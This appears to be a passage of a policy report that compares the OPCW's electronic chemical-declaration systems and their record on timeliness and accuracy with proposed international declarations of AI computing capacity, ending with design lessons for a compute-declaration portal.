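For new declarations, it would be cheaper to persuade the remaining states to use EDIS. The Secretariat would then not have to type in the declarations or trust a new system with confidential data. But neither training nor a better program raised the number of electronic filers between 2019 and 2022.

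EDIS also cannot help with the Secretariat's archives, which go back to 1997, because nobody is going to ask states to enter those declarations again. The case for AI is therefore stronger for old declarations than for new ones. The old ones also have no deadline, so staff could check the AI's results without holding up inspections.

The working group warned that similar systems elsewhere had required a large initial investment in training data, testing and staff. It proposed that the Secretariat start with a pilot on a small number of declarations, with close human supervision, and expand it as confidence in the results grew.

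## Are declarations earlier or more accurate now that many are electronic?

The OPCW expected SIX to reduce delivery delays, and it expected EDNA and EDIS to reduce mistakes in the figures. States are about as punctual now as they were soon after SIX opened. Accuracy is harder to judge because the OPCW publishes few measures of it and does not separate electronic declarations from paper ones.

### The 2007 decision

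The Executive Council, a group of member states that oversees the OPCW's work between yearly conferences, adopted a decision on late declarations in November 2007. According to an OPCW status report from January 2018, the decision asked all states to meet their deadlines and to tell the Secretariat as early as possible if they expected difficulties. It also asked the Secretariat to publicise the requirements at regional meetings and anywhere else it thought useful.

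The status reports do not mention any penalty for a state that ignores these requests. The Secretariat sends reminders before each deadline, offers help, and contacts states that it expected to hear from. Tonga owed its initial declaration under Article VI at the end of 2017 and still owed it in May 2025.

The Director-General has reported to the Council on late declarations since 2008, usually twice a year. The Council noted the report for 2025 in March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026).

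Few states give the warning the decision asks for. Denmark was the only one to do so before the deadline in 2025, and it filed 16 days late. Three states gave notice in 2026: Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore.

### How many states file on time?

In 2024, 76 of the 102 states that filed an ADPA met the deadline, or 75%. In 2025, 76 of 101 met it. In 2026, 72 states filed on time. The final total for 2026 is not yet known, but if it is again about 100, the share will be slightly lower than in the previous two years.

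These figures include nil declarations, which the Director-General's reports exclude from their trend analysis. The reports also count a state as on time if it files at least part of its declaration by the deadline. In 2022, for example, Finland was on the list of punctual states although it declared its Schedule 1 transfers in May.

The number of late states on this basis has changed a great deal since 2008. The figures up to 2022 come from the OPCW's report of January 2023, and the figure for 2025 comes from the filing dates that the OPCW published in April 2026:

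| Filed in | States that filed late | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 47 | First round after the Council's decision |
| 2009 | 34 | First round with EDNA |
| 2010 | 44 | EDNA 2.0 available |
| 2013 | 39 | EDNA 2.5 available |
| 2014 | 22 | Last round before SIX |
| 2015 | 17 | First full round with SIX |
| 2018 | 16 | 46 states used SIX for their ADPAs |
| 2019 | 8 | 46 states used SIX for their ADPAs |
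| 2020 | 28 | EDIS available; start of the pandemic |
| 2022 | 15 | |
| 2025 | 20 (by 31 December) | |

The largest fall came between 2013 and 2014, before any state could use SIX. It also didn't coincide with a release of EDNA, since version 2.5 was already available for the 2013 round. The OPCW does not explain the fall in its report.

Forecasts are a useful comparison. The states that file them tend to have larger chemical industries, and they can use the same software and the same channel. They are on time far more often:

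| Declaration | Filed in 2017 | Filed in 2022 | Filed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADPA | 76 of 92 (83%) | 67 of 82 (82%) | 69 of 89 (78%) |
| Schedule 1 forecast | 21 of 23 (91%) | 22 of 24 (92%) | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| Schedule 2 and 3 forecast (ADAA) | 43 of 44 (98%) | 37 of 39 (95%) | 35 of 37 (95%) |

Each of these rates was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2017, although about 20 more states had joined SIX. Each difference is only a few states at most, so the figures aren't evidence that punctuality is getting worse either.

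The on-time rate also looks better when it is calculated soon after the deadline, because the count leaves out the states that file latest. In June 2025 the OPCW reported that, of the 83 states with something to declare for 2024 that had filed by 31 May, 69 (83%) had filed on time. Seven more states had filed by the following March, the last of them Kuwait, a year late. The share was then 69 of 90, or 77%.

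### How much could faster delivery help?

The filing dates give a rough upper limit on what SIX could achieve. Including nil declarations, 25 states filed their ADPAs for 2024 after the deadline of 31 March 2025:

- Seven filed between 1 and 4 April.
- Two filed on 7 and 8 April.
- Three filed between 16 and 29 April.
- Thirteen filed in May or later.

A state that sends its declaration by diplomatic pouch might lose about nine days, as in the earlier example. Even if all nine late states that filed by 8 April had finished their declarations before the deadline and sent them by pouch, SIX would have raised the number on time only from 76 to 85 of 101, or 84%. The other 16 states must have been late for additional reasons, unless their pouches were exceptionally slow.

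The true gain would probably be smaller. Belgium filed one day late even though Brussels is only a few hours from The Hague by road. Belgium also missed both deadlines for its 2026 forecasts, one by more than a month.

States' own explanations support this. In 2017, 20 states filed at least part of their ADPA late, and four of them told the Secretariat why. Two had trouble collecting data, one had trouble with legislation or other national measures, and one cited logistical difficulties. SIX could have helped only with the logistical difficulties. The other 16 states gave no reason, so there are too few answers to generalise from.

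Some SIX users also file late. The number of ADPAs for 2024 received through SIX rose from 40 at the end of April 2025 to 43 at the end of May. Unless the April count missed some that had arrived on time, three states missed the deadline even though SIX delivers declarations the same day.

### Why the record cannot settle whether SIX works

SIX may still have improved punctuality. The number of states using it for their ADPAs rose only from 35 at the end of 2017 to 43 by the end of May 2025, so even if SIX had made all eight additional users punctual, the overall rate would not have changed much.

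Other events have had larger effects on lateness. The number of states declaring late more than tripled in 2020, when the deadline fell in the first weeks of the pandemic, and took two years to come down again. It had halved between 2018 and 2019, although 46 states used SIX in both years.

The Secretariat also met with late states to offer advice. Seven of the 14 states that filed late in 2016 filed on time in 2017, and the OPCW credited the meetings. Some of the seven would probably have improved anyway, since a state can be late once because an official was ill or a company was slow. Other states filed late in 2017, bringing that year's total to 16.

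Which states declare on time also changes every year. Between 2025 and 2026, 14 states dropped off the list of those on time and 10 joined it, a net fall of four. Sixty-two were on time in both years.

A better declaration system can make the timeliness figures look worse. The number of states that filed more than 30 days late fell from 23 in 2013 to 4 in 2015, then rose to 10 in 2017. The OPCW attributed the rise to its work on transfer discrepancies. When the Secretariat asked states about trade that their partners had declared, some that had missed the deadline sent in their declarations. Those states then counted as late, whereas states that file nothing are left out of the on-time rate.

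The obvious test would be to compare states that use SIX with those that do not. The public lists give filing dates but do not show how declarations were delivered or which states use SIX. The Secretariat has both sets of data and could easily make the comparison, but it has not published one.

Even that comparison could mislead, because well-organised governments are probably more likely both to join SIX and to file on time. A fairer test would compare the change in each state's filing dates after it began to use SIX with the change over the same years in states that did not use it. The Secretariat could do this too, because it has filing dates from before 2014.

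SIX could also give punctual states more time to check their figures, a benefit that the on-time rate doesn't measure. Of the 76 states that met the deadline in 2025, 26 completed their declarations in the last four days.

### Matching exports with imports

The Secretariat finds transfer discrepancies by comparing what the exporting and importing states declared for the same chemical and year. This is one of the few accuracy checks that do not depend on a single government's figures.

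The ADPAs for 2023 recorded 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals between member states. About half, 807, were above the declaration threshold. Of these, 567 showed discrepancies, according to the OPCW's annual report for 2024, so the importing and exporting states agreed on only 240, or 30%. The discrepancies involved 89 states.

Declarations of Schedule 1 transfers matched much more often than those for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. Both states notified and declared 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023, and only the receiving state did so for the other. These transfers are rare and usually small, which makes them easier to track. Both governments also give advance notice of each one, so they normally deal with the same shipment at the same time. For Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, each government adds up a year's trade separately and sees the other's figure only after a problem has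 emerged, if at all.

The annual report does not state how far apart two figures must be to count as a discrepancy, or break down the 567 cases by cause. Two honest governments could still arrive at different numbers.

Take the 1.80 tonnes of precursor that the trading company imported from Belgium in 2025, as a 60% solution, for Harbour Works. Suppose that the Belgian supplier sent a second, smaller load containing 0.70 tonnes of the precursor, which left Belgium on 29 December and arrived on 5 January. The table shows what Belgium might declare as its exports to the importing state for 2025:

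| What Belgium does | Belgium's exports (tonnes) | Declared imports (tonnes) | Difference (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only loads that arrived in 2025 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0 |
| Counts loads by the date they left | 2.50 | 1.80 | 0.70 |
| Does the same, but gives the weight of the whole solution | 4.17 | 1.80 | 2.37 |
| Names the Netherlands as the destination, because the goods were loaded onto a ship in Rotterdam | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

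The difference in the second row is a discrepancy if any difference counts as one, but not if the Secretariat ignores differences smaller than the chemical's declaration threshold, which is 1 tonne here. The mismatch would also return the next year, when the importing state would declare 0.70 tonnes that Belgium had already counted.

The third row shows a mistake about mixtures, which is easy to make because an invoice or customs form may give the weight of everything in the drum. Mixtures can also cause a mismatch without a mistake on either side, because a government that chose to include solutions of 30% or weaker, which are exempt, would report more trade than a partner that left them out.

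The fourth row comes from customs practice. Belgium would declare 2.50 tonnes of exports to the Netherlands, which would declare no imports because the goods only passed through. The importing state would declare 1.80 tonnes from Belgium, but Belgium would declare no exports to that state. One wrong destination entry would produce two mismatches. According to the OPCW (2025), participants at the annual meeting of National Authorities in November 2024 discussed the role of customs and the best ways to resolve transfer discrepancies.

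If the trading company had instead never told its government about the import, Belgium would declare 1.80 tonnes and the importing state nothing, so the difference would again be 1.80 tonnes. This case matters most because a weapons precursor would have entered a country without its government accounting for it, but the size of the difference does not distinguish it from confusion over Rotterdam.

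To find out which it was, someone has to check the companies' records, because the national totals do not list individual shipments. The Secretariat has to write to both governments, and each has to search its own data.

EDIS has little influence on most discrepancies. Belgium's 4.17 tonnes would pass its checks because the entry is consistent with the rest of Belgium's declaration. Some states also trade in scheduled chemicals without filing an ADPA, which leaves no figure to compare with their trading partner's. The annual report gives no earlier count to compare with the 567 cases, so it is unclear whether the software has reduced discrepancies.

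### What inspectors find

Inspectors can compare a declaration with the plant itself. They recorded no "uncertainties" at the 200 industrial facilities they inspected in 2024, but 11 inspections raised issues that required further attention. In 108 inspections (54%), they recommended that the state provide more information in its declarations.

This is a high proportion, but it does not mean that half of all declarations are wrong. A recommendation might concern a missing building number or a product described too vaguely, and the OPCW does not publish a breakdown by seriousness. It also does not report whether the states concerned had prepared their declarations electronically, which one would need to know to judge the software.

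Errors in declarations led to the three inspections at OCPFs that were not open to inspection. These made up about 2% of the 137 OCPF inspections that year and used roughly 24 inspector days. If the same proportion held for all 4,441 OCPFs listed as open to inspection, about 100 would be on the list by mistake. This estimate assumes that the inspected sites were typical, and because it is based on only three cases, the real number could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 280.

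Inspections also can't find sites that are wrongly missing from the list, because only listed sites can be selected for inspection. The three cases therefore give a rough idea of how many sites are listed by mistake, but not of how many are missing.

Most inspections also do not include chemical tests. Inspectors took samples for analysis at six of the 200 inspections in 2024 and at one inspection in the previous three years combined.

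### Which errors can software catch?

Software checks, comparisons between states and inspections each detect different errors:

| Error | Software at the National Authority | Comparison with the other state | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| National total does not match the site entries | Yes | Sometimes | Not needed |
| Kilograms entered instead of tonnes for a plant's consumption | No, if the software calculates the totals | No | Yes, if the site is inspected |
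| Export declared to the wrong country | No | Yes | No |
| Company fails to report an import | No | Yes, if the exporting state declares it | Rarely |
| State omits an OCPF | No | No | No, because the site is not in the draw |
| State deliberately hides a plant | No | Only if it also imports or exports scheduled chemicals | Only if inspectors have another reason to go there |

A mistake usually leaves an inconsistency in the declaration, because the person who made it was not trying to make the entries agree. A government that hides a plant can remove it from both the site entries and the national totals, and the declaration will then pass every consistency check. Software that finds inconsistencies could even help such a government by warning it about any it had overlooked.

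The Convention has a procedure for this situation, the challenge inspection, in which one member state asks the OPCW to inspect a site in another. No state requested one in 2022 or 2024.

The best-documented case of serious omissions is Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons. Because that declaration did not cover industry, neither EDIS nor the yearly deadlines were involved. From 2014 to the end of 2024, the Secretariat raised 26 issues with the declaration and resolved seven of them. Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding a chemical weapons production facility, four research and development facilities, six chemical warfare agents and a substantial amount of munitions.

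Staff found some of the problems by noticing gaps and contradictions in Syria's submissions, so careful reading of a declaration can reveal some of what a state has left out. But this took a dedicated team that questioned the government for a decade. Inspectors also detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a Syrian research centre in November 2018, and six years later Syria had still not provided enough information to close the issue.

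The Secretariat gained much better access after the government fell in December 2024. From March 2025 its teams visited 20 locations, interviewed experts from the weapons programme and collected about 6,000 documents. The OPCW says at least two of the locations could be declarable. In January 2026 the new authorities handed over another 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages. OPCW experts have scanned the pages and are now analysing them.

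## Who reports AI computing capacity today, and what would a treaty declaration contain?

No treaty requires states to declare their AI data centres or AI chips (the processors that train and run AI models) to an international body. Such compute declarations exist only in proposals. Some companies report some of this information to national governments, mainly because the United States wants to know where its exported chips end up.

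### An American proposal that lapsed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, proposed rules in September 2024 that came closest to a compute declaration. *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (Akin Gump, 2024) summarises the proposal. Firms would have reported every quarter on any AI model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. They would also have reported any cluster (a group of linked chips) that could do at least 10²⁰ calculations a second over connections of 300 gigabits a second or faster. The reports would have covered plans for the next six months, much as the ADAA covers a chemical plant's plans for the next year.

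According to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, a firm with nothing to report would have had to confirm that every quarter, but nil declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention are voluntary.

The cluster threshold was very high. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so a firm would have needed about 100,000 of them in one cluster to reach the threshold. Such a cluster could do 10²⁶ calculations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Training runs often reach only about a third of a cluster's theoretical speed, which would stretch this to about five weeks. A company could therefore have started and finished a reportable run between two quarterly reports, and the government would have known about it beforehand only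 from the six-month plans.

BIS wanted the information to judge whether AI systems were safe and reliable and could withstand cyberattacks. Firms would have sent the reports to their own government, and there was no provision for showing them to others.

The proposal was still not final in November 2024 and apparently never took effect. The US government has since repealed the October 2023 executive order it was based on, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. But the Commerce Department had already collected a first round of answers from major AI developers and computing providers through a similar compulsory survey, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. Large AI companies can evidently produce such figures when a government requires them.

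### Reports on exported chips

BIS issued a narrower rule in November 2026. Chinese companies cannot freely buy advanced American chips, but they had been renting them in data centres outside China. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Suppliers that report to BIS every month are exempt if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The reports contain detailed product information and are due on the first business day of the month after the transaction, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

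Suppose an American cloud company opens a data centre in Malaysia and receives 4,000 H100s there on 10 March 2027. The exporter must report the shipment by 1 April. If the shipment had been a Schedule 3 chemical, the OPCW would have learned of it around the end of March 2028, in a yearly total that left out company names.

BIS would still have to work out Eastgate's stock of chips by adding up shipments. The total would leave out chips that arrived before the rule took effect, and it would not fall if the owner scrapped 300 chips.

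The rule also requires a licence for shipments to any data centre worldwide that the supplier knows provides large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of calculations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

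Eastgate's 4,000 chips total 63 million TPP. If the owner rented a fifth of them to a Chinese company, Eastgate would cross the threshold, and its American ownership would not exempt it. Yet the whole site has only 4% of the 2024 proposal's minimum capacity for a cluster.

BIS counts linked data centres together if they operate as a single pool, so splitting the work between sites doesn't help the owner, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Suppliers also have to find out how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses to explain, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

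The rule may not last. BIS used to advise companies that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules, and Congress has not passed a bill that would give BIS clear authority over remote access (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). American policy had already changed several times. In January 2025 BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of licences and chip caps that would have required some foreign data centre operators to accept strict reporting to get more chips. BIS announced the end of that system four months later. The government withdrew another draft rule in March 2026 (Freifeld, 2026). The Convention's yearly deadlines, by contrast, have stayed the same since 1997, which gave the OPCW time to build software around them.

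### Tracking the chips

The proposed Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The act would also require chipmakers to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

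Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) lists several ways companies could prove where their chips are under the bill: site inspections, sworn statements, and signals that a chip sends when it connects to a network. The signals are the hardest to evade. A sworn statement is similar to the declarations the OPCW already receives, since someone has to go and check both.

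In March 2026, the US chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying which chips a customer has and where they are. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about the number of H100s one cluster would have needed to reach the 2024 threshold.

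Unlike a declaration, a tracking signal does not depend on the honesty of the state where the chip is. But it comes from an American company and covers only that company's products. China would have little reason to trust it, and other states would learn nothing from it about chips made in China. It also shows where a chip is but not what the chip computes.

### Malaysia and Europe

A state can declare only what its government knows. In December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked Washington for a list of importers. Because exporters now report to BIS every month, the US government may soon know more about chips arriving in Malaysia than the Malaysian government does.

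Malaysia plans to close this gap with its own law. Companies that want to build data centres would disclose who operates them, where they are and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual type of AI chip) they bring in, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The government also wants to know how much electricity the centres use. It will count only chips under US export controls and expects to present a data centre bill to parliament in 2027, The Straits Times reported in *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The Malaysian figures could therefore omit chips from Chinese manufacturers, which would hardly be acceptable in a treaty between the United States and China.

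Since 2024 the European Union has required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their electricity use, water use and waste heat every year. They do not have to report how many AI chips they have, but their electricity use gives a rough upper limit. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so a site whose equipment drew 5 megawatts could run at most about 4,000 H100s.

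The table shows the position in early December 2026:

| Scheme | Who reports | What they report | How often | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal of 2024 | AI developers and cluster owners, to BIS | Large training runs, large clusters and six-month plans | Quarterly | Apparently never in force |
| US export rule | Exporters, to BIS | Shipments to American-owned recipients in five countries | Monthly | In force |
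| Chip Security Act | Chipmakers, to the US government | Suspected diversion; location or inventory of exported chips | Not settled | Awaiting a vote |
| Malaysian disclosure rules | Data centres, to their government | Operator, location, electricity and US-controlled chips | "Ongoing" | Bill expected in 2027 |
| EU energy rules | Data centre operators, to a European database | Electricity, water and waste heat | Yearly | In force |

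### What would states declare to each other?

Researchers who study possible AI treaties have had to choose what a state would report. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which covers verification and self-reporting, suggests that a treaty would ideally restrict dangerous AI directly, perhaps by having an international body approve a "safety case", a developer's reasoned evidence that a system is safe. Because the science of AI safety is too immature for that, the paper uses the amount of computing in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, as a stand-in for danger.

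The Convention also uses quantities as a stand-in for risk, since 200 tonnes of an ordinary solvent are not a weapon. But its schedules list specific chemicals that matter for weapons. A count of calculations is closer to the OCPF category, which covers thousands of mostly harmless plants because of what their equipment could do.

The same paper raises the objection that international agreements may be unnecessary if the United States can keep its lead through strong export controls and very strong security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The US government would then need only its own export records, with no declarations from anyone else. The November rule weakens this argument a little, because the US government issued it after Chinese companies had found a legal way to use the chips without importing them.

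A treaty would also need to define the unit it counts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes several levels of hardware. An AI chip sits on a circuit board called an accelerator, a server holds several accelerators, racks of servers form a cluster, and a data centre houses one or more clusters. A declaration could therefore list Eastgate as one data centre, one cluster, 500 servers or 4,000 chips.

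Data centres are the easiest unit to count, but the total is a poor measure of AI computing capacity because many do ordinary work such as hosting websites. Malaysia had 55 in operation in November 2026, out of 117 approved projects, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026). Clusters are more relevant to training, but an owner can rewire a cluster or link it to another building. Chips are the least ambiguous unit, as long as the state also gives the model.

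Under the Convention, states declare both the production capacity of Schedule 2 sites and the quantity they actually handled. For a data centre, the hardware indicates only capacity. The equivalent of the quantity handled would be the computing used in particular training runs. A state would find that much harder to collect and prove, because the chips look the same whether they are training a model or recommending videos.

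### Chemicals and chips compared

| | Chemical declaration | Compute declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Object counted | Plant sites and tonnes of a chemical | Data centres, clusters or chips, and possibly training runs |
| Threshold | Fixed in the treaty, from 1 kg to 200 tonnes for most categories | From about 760 H100s (US rule of 2026) to about 100,000 (US proposal of 2024) |
| Change during a year | Quantities vary, but plants rarely move | Chips arrive by the thousand and tenants can change overnight |
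| Who has much to declare | 80 states with 5,502 facilities | A few firms at a high threshold, many more at a low one |
| Trade records | Yearly totals by partner country | Shipment records for individual chips, but renting leaves no customs record |
| Harm from a leak | Competitors learn capacities and quantities | Rivals also learn who rents what, and where to attack |

The number of entries would depend largely on the threshold. A cluster of H100s at the 12 million TPP threshold needs about one megawatt of electricity, and one at the 2024 cluster threshold needs about 130. Malaysian projects have secured 12.3 gigawatts of supply, according to The Business Times. If a tenth of that went to H100 servers, it could run about 1,200 clusters at the lower threshold or nine at the higher one, ignoring power for cooling. The actual mix of cluster sizes would fall somewhere in between.

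Newer chips would also push sites over a fixed threshold. Replacing Eastgate's H100s one for one with chips from Blackwell, a later Nvidia generation, would more than double its TPP. The OPCW has never had this problem, because a tonne of precursor is as useful to a weapons maker today as it was in 1997.

A few companies could do most of the reporting, because they might hold the figures for many countries. The Malaysian builders that one investment bank follows, for example, work mainly for American cloud companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. By contrast, Britain alone collects chemical data from about 350 organisations.

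It is less clear which state should make the declaration. Under the Convention, it is the state where the plant stands. Eastgate stands in Malaysia, but an American company owns the chips and a Chinese company might use them. If states declared by location, Malaysia would look like an AI power. If they declared by ownership, the United States would be answerable for buildings that only Malaysia can enter. The US export rule depends on where the user is headquartered, but a data centre's operator may not know who the user is. A Malaysian analyst quoted in The Straits Times said that colocation operators, which rent out space and power to companies that bring their own servers, may have little idea who ultimately uses the servers.

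Trade records for AI chips could be better than those for chemicals. Importing and exporting states agreed on only 30% of the larger chemical transfers they declared for 2023, partly because each added up a year's trade separately. A manufacturer can identify each chip, so two governments could compare their lists chip by chip. But a chip may cross one border alone and later cross another inside a server, and two states reporting honestly could then count it twice. Renting is a bigger problem. A Chinese company that uses Eastgate from Shanghai imports no chips, so its use would not appear in trade records.

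A leak of AI declarations would probably do more harm than a leak of chemical ones. Any member of the Convention can request the list of Schedule 2 sites, and a similar list for AI would help a spy who wanted to steal model weights, or a state planning sabotage. The addresses of the largest sites are hard to hide, since a site that draws 130 megawatts needs its own power lines. Smaller sites, exact chip counts and customers' names are easier to keep secret, and many Malaysian operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. The analyst thought the authorities should begin with a secure channel for the reports.

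## Which lessons hold for an international portal for declaring AI compute?

An international portal for compute declarations would do much the same work as EDIS, SIX and VIS, collecting figures from governments, protecting them in transit and comparing them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) draws lessons for AI from the OPCW's schedules, control of precursors and inspections, but not from its software. Most of the lessons below are therefore inferences from the OPCW's record, although some proposals for chip registries make similar recommendations on other grounds.

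### Agree the file format before building the tool

The Secretariat drafted a common file format before it had a tool to offer, so states with their own databases could keep them. The same approach would suit AI compute, because cloud companies presumably already track their chips in inventory systems, and converting an extract from one is easier than typing thousands of entries into a new program.

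A strict format also prevents some mistakes. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) warns that some countries use a comma to mark decimals and others to separate thousands, so "1,500" can mean 1.5 or 1500. Some states also report litres instead of kilograms. For chips, the format would have to specify the unit, because the same shipment could be reported as 10,000 accelerators or as 1,250 servers with eight accelerators each.

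*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap, Thorsteinson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chip manufacturers report to an international registry and suggests that industry bodies help develop standard data formats. Ansari recommends that governments start coordinating registry standards now, before more ambitious verification technology is ready.

An early format can go out of date, though. The OPCW's *Common Transmission File Structure* (2003) lists at least six versions between March 1999 and January 2003, one of which replaced all the old forms. XML later became the main format. AI hardware changes faster than chemical declarations do. An early format also doesn't guarantee an early tool. In late 2001 the Secretariat invited delegations to a demonstration of declaration software built on the format (OPCW, 2001), but EDNA came out only in 2008.

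These are reasons to keep the format small, but they don't justify delaying it. The format needs only the facts that every declaration will contain, such as the site, the owner, the chip model, the serial numbers and the date. The names and speeds of chip models can go in a separate list that the agency updates whenever a manufacturer releases a new model. This would avoid a problem with EDIS, whose users could not declare newly scheduled chemicals until the OPCW had updated the whole program.

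### Keep preparation, transmission and storage separate

In 2020 the OPCW replaced EDNA and the SIX portal while it was still designing a new industry module for VIS. That module has since fallen behind schedule, but states have kept filing declarations. If one program had done the work of EDNA, the SIX portal and VIS, the delay would have held up the two replacements as well.

A single online system has two advantages. Britain's portal checks companies' figures before accepting them, which SIX cannot do with encrypted files, and nobody has to carry data to another network.

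But British companies must already give their government this information. An international version would put every state's draft declarations on one server connected to the internet, so a single break-in could expose them all. Governments would probably refuse to draft sensitive declarations there.

The agency could recover much of the benefit by giving states a checking program to run on their own computers before they encrypt the file. EDNA had a similar function, which the OPCW advertised as a way to validate files from other software. Someone would still have to carry the files to the offline network for as long as the agency keeps them there.

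### Should states have to use the electronic channel?

States can choose how they file with the OPCW, so the Secretariat has to handle electronic files, scans and paper. According to the OPCW, some states submit an electronic declaration and then a paper copy that they describe as the "authoritative" version, so staff have to check one against the other. A compute treaty could prevent this by stating that the electronic file is the official declaration.

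If the portal were compulsory, the agency might receive fewer declarations. A government whose security rules forbid sending secrets over the internet, or whose only trained official has left, might file nothing, which would be worse than filing on paper.

The agency running an AI compute portal should require a standard file format but let states choose how to deliver the file. The OPCW Secretariat loses time when it has to type in declarations, however they arrive. The agency would also need a second means of delivery for when the portal is down, and having a diplomat deliver a disc would be enough.

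Small states could be exempted from filing electronically without creating much work for the agency. By the end of May 2021, the OPCW had received 81 ADPAs with something to process. Of these, 54 (67%) were at least partly electronic, and they contained 95% of all the declared plant sites and facilities. Staff therefore had to type in at most 5% of the sites, or roughly 275 if the total was similar to that for 2024. A government with one declarable data centre could likewise send a single page, which the agency would need only a few minutes to enter.

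### Give governments something back

An official who uses a portal only to meet an obligation has little reason to learn it well. The British portal pre-fills forms and, according to the CWC UK National Authority's guide for companies, also lets them view their previous declarations. The Secretariat has likewise made SIX more useful by sending more documents through it.

A compute portal could give every importing state a list of the shipments that other states had declared as exports to it. Malaysia has already requested this kind of information, asking the United States who is buying American chips for use in Malaysia. The agency would show each government only the entries that name its own country, which would limit how much commercial information it passed on.

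This service could make the comparison between exports and imports useless. A government that had already seen the exporter's list could copy it into its own declaration, and the two would match even if chips had gone missing. The agency should therefore release the exporter's list only after the importing state has filed its own declaration. The importing government would have to wait a few weeks, but it would still learn about companies that had not reported to it.

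### Plan for lost keys and departing staff

Officials who log in to SIX a few times a year often find problems with their accounts just before a deadline. The rules for replacing people are sensible, since the registration form lets a state add a user, remove particular users or cancel everyone's access at once, according to the OPCW. However, a user who can no longer open a key must report it under the same clause as one whose key has been stolen, and the Secretariat may start a security investigation. Someone who has only changed laptops may therefore be reluctant to report the problem.

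A compute portal should make routine declarations easy. Each state could register at least two people, and the agency could ask each of them to send a blank test file a month before the deadline. If a test failed, there would still be time to issue a new key. States sent similar test documents in the SIX pilot (OPCW, 2014).

More users also mean more accounts for a spy to attack. The agency could limit the damage from a stolen account by letting some accounts upload declarations but not download anything. A spy could still use a stolen upload account to send a false declaration, so the agency would need to confirm unexpected declarations by telephone.

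### Pay for the replacement from the start

The OPCW replaced EDNA after 11 years, and the age of VIS's industry module now worries its owners. SIX also depends on commercial software that a supplier could discontinue. Any portal will need replacing, probably while states still depend on it.

The agency could save for a replacement. If a portal cost €12 million to build and lasted 12 years, the agency would need to set aside €1 million a year, before inflation. Governments may object to paying into a fund while the software still works, and finance ministries tend to see such reserves as spare money. But a sudden request for €12 million in the twelfth year would be harder to approve, and if governments refused, the agency would be left with an unreliable system.

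Money would not have solved all of the OPCW's problems. For example, work on the new VIS module stalled because people left the team. The agency that runs the AI compute portal should therefore also keep its documentation up to date and make sure that at least two employees understand each part of the system.

### Match exports with imports, chip by chip

Several proposals for chip registries include some comparison of records. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield et al., 2024) describes a ledger of transfers, reported by producers and resellers, that auditors could use to detect diversion. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that inspectors compare the registry with factory logs, customs documents and buyers' purchase records.

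At the OPCW, comparing yearly totals leaves many differences unresolved. In the declarations for 2019, 581 of the 817 larger transfers (71%) did not match, according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022). The share for 2023 was almost the same, at 70%, so replacing EDNA with EDIS evidently did not help. Comparing serial numbers should work better, as a worked example shows.

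Suppose a compute treaty requires exporting and importing states to declare their shipments within 30 days of the end of each quarter and to list the serial number of each accelerator. An American supplier sells 10,000 accelerators, installed in 1,250 servers, to Eastgate, the data centre in Malaysia from the earlier example. The servers travel in two loads. The first, with 1,120 servers, reaches Malaysia on 8 February 2028. The other 130 servers leave on 30 March and arrive on 3 April.

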